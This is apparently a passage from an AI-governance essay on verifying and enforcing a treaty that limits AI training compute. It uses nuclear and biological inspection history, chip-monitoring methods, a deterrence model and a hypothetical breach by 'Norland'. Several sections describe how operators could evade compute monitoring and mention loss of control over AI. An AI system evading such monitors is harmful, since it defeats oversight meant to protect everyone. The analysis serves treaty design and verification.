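Here *F*, *P* and *W* are the masses of the uranium fed in, the enriched product and the depleted waste, and each *x* is the share of uranium-235 in that material. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported apparent discrepancies at both of the country's enrichment plants.

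A discrepancy could mean hidden bomb material or bad bookkeeping. The older plant's managers had measured the enriched uranium carefully, but had no formal system for controlling measurements of the waste because it was worth so little. If a plant produced 100 tonnes of waste, even an error of 0.02 percentage points in its measured uranium-235 content would put the total off by 20 kilograms, and the IAEA treats 25 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb.

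The inspectors therefore compared the accounts with other records, including the plant's electricity use since 1980. The rules required South Africa to keep records for only five years, but many went back to the mid-1970s. The records were consistent with one another and with the declared output, so the inspectors reported finding no evidence that the declaration was incomplete.

They had also visited Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert, where they saw a metal shed and found no sign of nuclear testing. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about the bombs. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) then described two shafts at Vastrap that South Africa had prepared for underground tests but never used. So they had been right about the testing, but had missed what the site was for.

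A week before the speech, De Klerk had ordered officials to destroy the programme's documents, and they finished the day before it. The inspectors therefore had to rely on surviving log books, dismantling lists, interviews and many thousands of operating records from the enrichment plant. They matched the serial numbers of leftover bomb parts to the logs and audited every transfer of bomb-grade uranium. They concluded that all of that uranium had been returned, and further work reduced the older plant's discrepancy to within normal uncertainty. The newer plant's discrepancy was still unexplained, and nobody had kept records of the natural and depleted uranium used in the weapons programme.

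South Africa let the inspectors into every facility they asked to see and gave them a standing invitation to return. Even so, the IAEA did not list the country among those with no sign of undeclared nuclear activity until its safeguards statement for 2010, according to the Belfer Center. An IAEA paper concludes that inspectors need a high level of cooperation from the state to check effectively whether its declaration is complete. A government that has just been caught hiding an AI programme may be much less cooperative than South Africa was.

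### South Korea's undeclared experiments

South Korea had accepted safeguards in 1975, so its hidden nuclear work broke its obligations. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) reports that the government refused to let inspectors visit a laser laboratory at the state's atomic research institute in December 2002 and again in April 2003. It admitted them in March 2004 but did not let them take samples. That August, after a new agreement required it to declare more, it disclosed that scientists at the institute had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000.

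The experiments had produced 200 milligrams of uranium enriched to about 10% on average, which contained less than a millionth of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb. The government said it had only recently learned of the work, which the institute's president had authorised.

Inspectors had themselves found traces of another activity in 1997, when they detected particles containing plutonium in samples from a research reactor in Seoul. South Korea did not acknowledge any plutonium separation when the IAEA raised the matter in 1999, but in March 2004 it admitted to a 1982 experiment.

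The IAEA sealed the main equipment from both experiments, but it could not reconstruct the full history of the work. South Korea said it had made about 154 kilograms of uranium metal in the 1980s, and it had dismantled the laboratories in 1994. The surviving records matched the declaration, but inspectors could not confirm the amount. No operating records of the plutonium experiment remained.

In November 2004 the board of the IAEA (2004) called South Korea's failure to report the work a matter of "serious concern" but noted that the quantities were small. South Korea's delegate, quoted in China Daily (2004), said no country at the meeting supported referring the case to the Security Council. Several diplomats from non-aligned countries complained of a double standard, because the United States was taking a much harder line on Iran. "Allies of the U.S. can do what they want," one said.

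The complaint was partly justified. Washington stressed that Iran had concealed its enrichment work for nearly two decades, but South Korea had hidden its plutonium experiment for even longer. Scale was the better reason for treating the two countries differently, since Iran was building an industrial enrichment plant. An AI treaty body could avoid part of this argument by deciding beforehand how scale, duration and cooperation affect its response.

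The investigation ended in June 2008, when the IAEA reported "no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities", according to the Arms Control Association. *Research on the IAEA State-Level Safeguards Approach in KAERI* records that South Korea moved to integrated safeguards the next month. Under this system, a state with a clean finding usually receives fewer routine inspections, which gives it a reason to cooperate.

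### The visits to Russian biological sites

Inspections of the former Soviet biological weapons programme went much worse. In September 1992 Russia agreed with the United States and Britain to allow visits to any non-military biological site at any time. Visitors could take samples and interview staff. Russian teams would then make comparable visits in the other two countries, and the three governments would work out rules for military sites later.

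American and British teams visited Russian civilian sites in 1993 and 1994. Russian teams then visited American and British sites, including Pfizer plants, and American drug companies worried about their trade secrets. The governments never agreed on visits to the military sites, where the Soviet Union had done some of its most important work, and the process had collapsed by 1996. David Kelly, a British inspector who took part, later concluded that the agreement had failed.

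Russia had not given a full account of the Soviet programme, so visitors had no reliable declaration to check. An AI agreement that opened a state's civilian data centres but postponed access to its military ones could fail in the same way. The treaty body should settle access to military sites before it lifts any sanctions, because the violator has less reason to grant access afterwards.

### Defence work that may continue

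A treaty can let parties continue some dangerous work openly. Chemical defence laboratories need real nerve agents to test masks, detectors and antidotes, so the Chemical Weapons Convention allows each party to hold up to one tonne of the most dangerous listed chemicals for all permitted purposes combined. A party may make them at one small-scale facility, where no reaction vessel can exceed 100 litres, and may make up to 10 kilograms a year at one other facility for protective work. Each year the party declares its planned and actual production, and inspectors visit the facilities.

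These limits let inspectors check quantities without proving what a government intends. A tonne of sarin could still kill many people, but it is less than a thousandth of what Syria declared.

An AI treaty could also allow each party one declared defence laboratory, but limiting how much the laboratory produces would not work, because anyone who has a model can copy it. The treaty would instead need to limit the laboratory's chips and keep its models off outside networks. With 100 H100s, the laboratory would need almost four months to reach the MIRI draft's compute ceiling, so monthly inspections could catch a forbidden training run before it finished.

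### The submarine exemption

The nuclear rules also contain a much looser exception. Paragraph 14 of the standard safeguards agreement lets a state without nuclear weapons take uranium out of safeguards while using it for a military purpose that the treaty does not forbid, such as powering submarines. The state must tell the IAEA how much uranium it has taken out, but does not have to reveal classified details of how the uranium is used.

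This exemption became controversial in September 2021, when Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS, a partnership that would give Australia nuclear-powered submarines. British and American submarines run on weapons-grade uranium. Sébastien Philippe, a researcher at Princeton, estimated that six to twelve submarines would need three to six tonnes of this uranium. That is about 500 kilograms per submarine, enough for nearly 20 bombs by the IAEA's measure.

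China argues that transferring nuclear-powered submarines to Australia violates the purpose of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Australia replies that the reactors will arrive as welded units that need no refuelling, and that it will not enrich or reprocess uranium for the submarines. It has also been negotiating special verification arrangements with the IAEA. Australia is very unlikely to be planning a bomb, but other countries could cite the precedent while accepting fewer safeguards. Iran told the IAEA in 2018 that it intended to develop naval reactors.

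A similar clause would be more dangerous in an AI treaty. Extracting uranium from a sealed submarine reactor would be slow and conspicuous, while the operator of a military data centre could switch its chips to forbidden training in minutes.

Article VII of the MIRI draft allows more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors at military and intelligence sites, but the technical body must still verify that the sites do no forbidden work. Scher and colleagues concede that unequal checks could make the agreement less viable if countries consider them unfair. Lighter checks would also give a cheating state an obvious place to hide its work.

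Limits on equipment could partly make up for the lost access. Training with 2025 algorithms requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. The technical body could therefore require slow connections at sensitive sites, which would let the sites run existing models but make training impractical. Better methods of training over slow connections would weaken this safeguard, and the draft restricts research on them.

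### Checking what the chips are doing

The draft provides for continuous monitoring at ordinary data centres, as already happens in other industries. Scher and colleagues point out that two government inspectors are based at each American commercial nuclear plant and that the IAEA uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals worldwide. Such methods can show that chips are present or switched off, but it is harder to show what a running chip is computing. The table combines the draft's methods with the assessment by Baker and colleagues.

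| Check | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors, cameras and seals | Whether the declared chips are present, running or switched off | In routine use in other industries |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Forbidden work missing from the records | Could start soon, but their effectiveness is unclear |
| Power meters and other sensors | How much computation a site does in total | Needs research on turning readings into reliable totals |
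| Taps on the traffic between chips | Whether the work matches the declaration | Needs suitable devices and better methods of analysis |
| Rerunning declared work | Whether a job produced the declared result | Needs trusted computers and protection against faked data |
| Security features inside chips | What each chip has done | Some features are common, but versions that could resist a state need more development |

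Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that chip security features able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Late in 2025 they knew of no significant progress and thought the work would still take that long. For now, a treaty would have to rely mainly on people at the site, or require chips to stay off where inspectors could not check them.

Rerunning work is similar to auditing South Africa's plant records. The operator declares every job and keeps the code, the data and copies of the model from different stages of training. Inspectors choose segments at random, repeat them on a computer that both sides trust, and compare the results. If a share *f* of the segments is false, inspectors who check *n* segments will find at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of finding one, they need 29 checks if 10% of the segments are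 false and about 300 if 1% are.

The calculation assumes that a rerun always exposes a false segment. But chips can give slightly different answers when they repeat a computation, and a dishonest operator might design code or data to pass the test. Baker and colleagues list both as problems for further research.

Reruns also cannot find work that the operator left out of the declaration. Inspectors could look for it by using power readings to estimate the site's total computation and subtracting the declared jobs. Small errors matter here too, as they did with South Africa's uranium. If the estimate for a site with 10,000 H100s were accurate only to within 5%, the work of 500 chips could go unnoticed. Those chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in 23 days. If the estimate were accurate to within 1%, a hidden run of the same size would take almost four months.

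### Why inspections expose secrets

A check that reassures a rival can also reveal things that would help it in a war. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, 2020) argues that this is the main obstacle to arms control. A state will not accept limits unless it can see that its rival is complying, but the rival will not allow access that would leave it more vulnerable to attack.

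One case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. American intelligence used the UN inspections to eavesdrop on the organisations that protected Saddam Hussein and helped hide weapons. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed some of those organisations' buildings. Iraq therefore had reason to fear inspectors even after it had destroyed its weapons.

Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that AI could make the problem worse. Better analysis lets inspectors detect more violations from the same records, but also infer more about everything else at the site. Domestic opponents of the treaty can then cite any remaining uncertainty to demand still more access. Daley recalls the test-ban talks of 1963, when Washington wanted seven inspections a year and Moscow offered three. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

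Better analysis helps inspectors reach a deal only if the host will still show as much as they need. Suppose inspectors need to see at least 40% of a site's records to be confident, and the host will show at most 50%, so a deal is possible. With better tools, the inspectors need only 20%, but the host now fears what they could learn and will show less. A deal is still possible if the host will show 30%, but not if it will show only 15%.

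Engineers could ease this trade-off by building devices that reveal only the answer to an agreed question. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to confirm that a nuclear warhead is genuine without revealing its design. For AI, a computer that both sides had secured could rerun a job and report only whether the job matched the declaration. Daley's argument applies much more strongly to raw records than to such a device, because better analysis would extract little from a single yes or no. But each side would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the device, and nobody has built one that rival governments trust for this purpose.

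States can also use managed access, which the Chemical Weapons Convention permits during challenge inspections. The host may cover equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to some rooms, which they choose at random, but it must try to answer their concerns in another way. At a military data centre, the host could hide the results of its work while letting inspectors count the chips and measure their power use.

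Arms control has also involved very intrusive inspections. The INF Treaty let inspectors stay outside certain missile plants for up to thirteen years to weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles large enough to carry a missile. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear explosions at the test sites. That experiment helped bring into force a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests, which both countries ratified in 1990. These successes came when relations were improving, which supports Panda's view that politics has been a bigger obstacle to nuclear verification than technology.

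Once a state's covert programme has been exposed, its rivals know that the programme exists and where at least some of it is. The state can therefore no longer reasonably object that admitting inspectors would reveal the site. It may still have legitimate secrets, such as the software flaws it was trying to repair, and inspectors should protect those.

### What to do with a forbidden model

Inspectors cannot prove that a state has deleted every copy of a forbidden model, though deletion seems the obvious remedy, especially if the main fear is loss of control. They can only watch the state erase the copies they know about. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, so a copy fits on a portable drive.

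The state could also retrain the model. In South Africa, inspectors counted an item as destroyed if, for example, restoring it would be no faster or cheaper than building a new one. Deleting all copies of a model would meet that standard, but a state that kept the code, the data and enough chips could soon train a new one. Deletion therefore achieves little unless inspectors also control the chips and the training materials.

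Deleting the model too early would destroy evidence of what it could do and how the state had used it. The IAEA recommended that South Africa keep its remaining weapons records for three months in case inspectors had more questions, and then destroy them. An AI treaty body could similarly keep the model sealed until it had finished reconstructing the programme's history.

To store the model under seal, technicians could encrypt it and divide the key among the state, its main rival and the treaty body, so that none of them could decrypt it alone. This would preserve the evidence and allow later safety research, but thieves or a future government might try to recover the model, and the state might have kept another copy. Storage can also last much longer than anyone planned. In 2024, South Africa still had highly enriched uranium, which it had declared to the IAEA, according to Bloomberg's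 *South Africa still owns highly enriched uranium, report says* (2024).

The state may ask to use the model under supervision, perhaps to find flaws in hospital software. Inspectors would have to record and limit the model's answers, because the state could use them to train another model. A model that its owners might not be able to control would be too dangerous to use even with these safeguards.

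The safest default is to seal the model, finish the investigation and then delete it. The parties should make an exception only if they would have allowed a compliant state to train and use the same model. If the violating state has already released the model publicly, the parties cannot recall it. Scher and colleagues think the parties could still block large amounts of further training to improve it, because that would need monitored chips.

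The staff will remember which methods worked and which failed, whatever happens to the model. After the South Korean experiments, the research institute kept developing lasers for non-nuclear work, and the IAEA noted that these lasers could be suitable for enriching uranium. In 1994, an international centre in Moscow began paying former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research, partly to stop them from selling their skills. AI researchers might need similar support, although private companies would probably compete to hire them.

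The treaty body can at least ask the researchers what they discovered and adjust its limits. If they found a way to train equally capable models with less computation, lowering the computation limit would cancel that advantage but would also restrict countries that had obeyed the treaty and did not know the method. Sharing the method with those countries would be fairer but would help more people train dangerous models.

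## Choosing a response: a worked case

After examining the facts, the justification and the law, an adviser has to recommend a response. The recommendation should depend on how certain the breach is, how dangerous the programme would be if it continued, how soon the state could have the forbidden capability, how strong its defensive claim is, and whether the rule it broke is sound. The procedure below is a suggestion.

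### What each finding decides

Confidence in the facts limits how severe the response can be. The danger and the breakout time determine how fast the treaty body must move. If an investigation would take longer than the programme needs to finish, the body should seek a temporary shutdown before investigating. The defensive claim affects which parts of the work may continue. The quality of the rule matters only for the future, because even a bad rule was binding at the time of the breach.

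Breakout time can shrink even while every country obeys the treaty. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the follower secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up, which is its breakout time. Two years into the pause it would need only 5.7 months, because the model assumes that both countries keep adding chips, yet the gap between them would look the same. The leader keeps its lead only if it can discover the breach and restart its own work within that time. A treaty body should therefore recalculate breakout time at every review.

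These calculations assume that dangerous AI needs many chips. Commenters on *AI 2040* discussed the possibility that researchers might find an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence. If they did, the number of hidden chips would be a poor guide to breakout time.

| Findings | Suggested response |
|---|---|
| Weak evidence, long breakout time | Ask for an explanation and keep watching |
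| Weak evidence, serious danger, short breakout time | Inspect at once and seek a brief shutdown, without penalties |
| Strong evidence, weak defensive claim, sound rule | Enforce, then oversee whatever remains |
| Strong evidence, credible defensive claim, sound rule | Stop the hidden work, penalise the concealment, and let the defensive part continue under oversight |
| Strong evidence, credible defensive claim, poor rule | Freeze the programme, put it under oversight, then renegotiate the rule for everyone |
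| Strong evidence, weak defensive claim, poor rule | Enforce first, and let a party that obeyed the rule propose the change |
| The forbidden capability already exists | Contain it before deciding anything else |

### A simple model of the decision to cheat

The response to one breach also affects the next state that considers cheating. The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A state that cheats gains *G* if nobody notices and loses *L* if others catch it, which happens with probability *p*. A state that obeys suffers harm *H* if its rival cheats, which happens with probability *q*. Assume that cheating removes this harm. The state then cheats when

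(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* > −*qH*

Deterrence therefore requires *p* above (*G* + *qH*) / (*G* + *L*). If *G* and *L* are both 10, *H* is 30 and *q* is 0.2, that threshold is 0.8. If verification cuts *q*, the chance that the rival cheats, to 0.02, the threshold falls to 0.53. The state would still gain as much from cheating, but complying is now much less risky.

| Response | Term it changes | Example | Detection needed to deter |
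|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Starting values | 80% |
| Verifying the rival's compliance | Lowers *q* | 0.2 to 0.02 | 53% |
| Heavier penalties | Raises *L* | 10 to 20 | 53% |
| Help with defence against a rival | Lowers *H* | 30 to 15 | 65% |
| Renegotiation that permits part of the work | Lowers *G* | 10 to 5 | 73% |
| Inspections and oversight of the state itself | Raises *p* | 50% to 85% | Still 80%, which inspectors now exceed |

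The penalty must also be greater than *qH*, which is 6 at the starting values. If it is smaller, the threshold is above 100% and even certain detection would not deter the state.

Verification can reduce *G* as well as *q*. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements by how much the first state to defect would improve its chance of winning the race. A verified agreement makes a large lead harder to build, even if it can look fragile because its members could defect suddenly. *IAEA Solution* (2022) describes another way to lower *G*, in which the leader shares some discoveries so that laggards have less reason to compete. In that model, sharing can work even if nobody can verify compliance. Sharing would be risky for AI if the discoveries also made dangerous systems easier to build.

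Gan's more detailed model gives a much lower threshold. In its main example, a country gets 2.5 from obeying, 3.2 from cheating successfully, and 1.0 from cheating and getting caught. A 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating, because success adds little to what the country already has and it expects its rival to comply. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either country in the example would pay for. A treaty body that fears even one successful breach therefore needs better detection than deterrence alone requires.

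The simple model leaves out the danger that a state loses control of its AI, which would harm the cheat as well as everyone else. Suppose leaders see a 5% chance that an undetected programme escapes their control, and count such an escape as a loss of 100. The expected loss of 5 halves *G*, so the threshold falls from 80% to 73%. If leaders thought the danger was greater, cheating could become unattractive whatever the chance of detection.

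That fear can also weaken the threat meant to deter cheating. Gan finds that if a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather stay paused than restart in response to a breach. Its rival then has no reason to believe the threat, however good the monitoring is. In this scenario, the threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* says it is unclear whether deterrence would increase the risk from misaligned AI overall.

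The simple model also covers only one decision and treats *p* and *q* as known. In practice each government has to guess them, and every discovered breach gives other governments a reason to raise their estimate of *q*.

### Fifty thousand hidden chips

Suppose a state called Norland belongs to a treaty with the MIRI draft's limits and deadlines. Norland has no seat on the executive council, which consists of the United States and China. Its hostile neighbour, Estmark, never joined the treaty.

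On day 0, an engineer gives another party a list of serial numbers for AI chips in Norland. None of them is in the register that Norland must update every 90 days. Using the error rates from the earlier example of weighing evidence, the treaty body raises its estimate of the chance of a covert programme from 5% to 39%. The party that received the list privately asks Norland to explain. Satellite images then show a large cooling plant at a site that Norland describes as a food warehouse. Because the images have no connection with the engineer, the treaty body raises its estimate to 88%, which is enough for an inspection but just short of the 90% suggested for a finding of material breach.

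Norland replies on day 5. It admits to having 50,000 H100-equivalents, which began work seven weeks earlier. It says they search for flaws in the software of its hospitals and power grid, and that it hid them because Estmark might attack the site.

This admission alone proves a breach of the limit on unmonitored chips. The site is small by current standards. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the most powerful AI data centre of 2026 at 1.4 million H100-equivalents, though the leading ones in mid-2024 had 100,000. Norland's site could still draw a lot of electricity. Google's Omaha data centre supports 199,000 H100-equivalents with 237 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, so 50,000 similar chips would need about 60 MW.

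The council does not yet know what the chips have computed. Its technical staff think a dangerous model would probably take 10^27 FLOP to train, but they cannot rule out 10^26. The breakout time depends on how many of the chips are running.

| Chips running | Time to 10^24 FLOP (the treaty's ceiling) | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3.9 days | 13 months | 10.6 years |
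| 50,000 | 5.6 hours | 23 days | 7.6 months |

In seven weeks at full power, Norland could have passed 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The council therefore cannot wait for a full investigation. On day 5 it finds that Norland has broken the chip limit, orders it to switch the chips off, and calls for an inspection. Norland must admit inspectors within 24 hours.

On day 6 the inspectors seal the equipment, then start questioning staff and examining the hardware by hand. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* also proposes the last two methods for routine checks. Electricity records show that only about 3,000 chips ever ran. Even those could have exceeded the training ceiling about 13 times over, so low power use does not clear Norland. The inspectors rerun a random sample of the logged jobs and find that existing models were scanning software, as Norland said.

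The next test is whether the programme's size fits its stated purpose. Norland scans 42,000 programs a week, and each takes one chip about 12 hours, so the scanning requires 3,000 chips. Norland says the other 47,000 chips are a reserve in case Estmark builds something dangerous, so they are not part of the scanning work. Norland had a fair reason to keep the location from Estmark, but it could have told the treaty body in confidence.

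The chip limit is sound, because Norland could have done all its scanning in a monitored facility. The training ceiling may be too low for a country that faces an unrestricted rival, but Norland can ask for a waiver, as any other party can.

Given these findings, enforcement should come first, followed by oversight, and any renegotiation should be kept separate. The deadlines up to day 6 come from the MIRI draft, and the later ones are suggestions.

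| Deadline | Action |
|---|---|
| 36 hours | Norland acknowledges the question |
| Day 5 | Norland explains. The council finds a breach, orders a shutdown and calls for an inspection |
| Day 6 | Inspectors enter and seal the chips, models and records |
| Day 20 | Norland declares every related site, supplier, chip and model |
| Day 35 | Inspectors report what the chips computed |
| Day 45 | The council declares a material breach. Norland moves 3,000 chips to a monitored facility and surrenders 47,000 |
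| Day 90 | The council reviews compliance and begins to consider any request for a waiver |

If the council let Norland register all 50,000 chips and keep them, as a compliant party could have done, *L* would be close to zero, and no amount of detection would deter the next state. The other parties should also deal with Norland's fear of Estmark, since that fear made cheating more attractive. They could block chip exports to Estmark and help Norland repair the flaws it finds.

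### If Norland refuses access

If Norland turns the inspectors away on day 6, it commits another breach, which the council can penalise at once. The refusal also makes its claim that the programme is defensive much weaker. In the earlier example, refusal cut the probability that a programme was defensive from 50% to 25%.

The council must now allow for the possibility that all 50,000 chips are running, which would add 3 × 10^25 FLOP a week. On day 7 it should call for a halt to chip deliveries and for sanctions on the organisations that run the site. It should also offer an inspection in which Norland may cover sensitive equipment, with a final deadline of day 10. Until Norland accepts, the council should not discuss a waiver.

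Thermal images could help in the meantime, because 3,000 chips give off far less heat than 50,000. If the site appears nearly idle, the parties have months for sanctions to work. If it is running at full power, some governments will want to sabotage it. Their case would be stronger than before, but still well short of the near certainty that force requires, because heat shows only that the chips are busy, not whether they are training a forbidden model.

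### If a forbidden model already exists

Suppose instead that Norland admits the inspectors and they find a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the ceiling. Switching off the cluster would not be enough, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Scher and colleagues warn that once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, controls must cover the use of models as well as their training. Inspectors would need to check Norland's declared data centres for copies, including centres that were only running permitted models.

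The council should require Norland to take the model offline and seal it on day 6, without waiting for the full declaration, and have technicians test it within two weeks. It should promptly tell the other parties what the tests show, because a government with only rumours to go on may assume the worst and start its own programme.

The defensive claim is now much harder to believe, since existing models were already doing the scanning. Norland should surrender all 50,000 chips. The treaty body could continue the scanning on its own equipment, so that hospitals do not suffer for their government's breach. If a later waiver allows larger models, Norland should wait longer than the other parties before using it, so that its head start is cancelled.

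### How the choice can go wrong

If a treaty body publicly accused Norland on day 0, when the engineer's list is the only evidence, there would be a 61% chance that Norland was innocent. False accusations are unjust, and they also weaken deterrence. If a state that obeys still has a 10% chance of suffering the penalty, its expected payoff from obeying falls by 1 in the model, and the chance of detection needed to deter it from cheating rises from 80% to 85%. Questioning Norland privately carries little of this risk.

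Delay is the opposite danger. Gan gives the example of a treaty designed to detect any breach within a year, which is fast enough at the start of the pause. But a follower that starts cheating a year into the pause needs only 8.6 months to catch up, so inspectors who discover the breach after ten months have met their target and are still too late. The MIRI draft could also cause delay, because the inspected party must approve the inspection team. Under the draft, the technical body is to keep lists of approved inspectors, which should prevent this delay as long as a state cannot withdraw its approval once an inspection begins.

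The treaty body might also be gentler with a powerful state or its allies, as some diplomats alleged when South Korea was not referred to the Security Council. If allies shielded a state from most penalties, *L* might be 2 instead of 10. The threshold would be 133%, so even certain detection would not deter that state. Other states would expect more cheating. If they doubled *q* to 0.4, their threshold would rise to 110%, even though they still faced the full penalty. Penalties fixed in advance according to the scale and length of a breach would make favouritism harder to hide.

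The most serious flaw is that a council member can judge its own case. If the 50,000 chips belonged to China or the United States, the accused country could veto both the finding and the inspection on day 5.

If neither country would give up its vote in its own case, the treaty could at least separate publishing evidence from deciding penalties. The draft already lets the head of the technical body publish test results on declared models if that may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. Negotiators could extend this power to evidence of suspected breaches and protect it from the council's veto. The accused country could still block a penalty, but the other parties would have the evidence they needed to decide whether to impose sanctions themselves.
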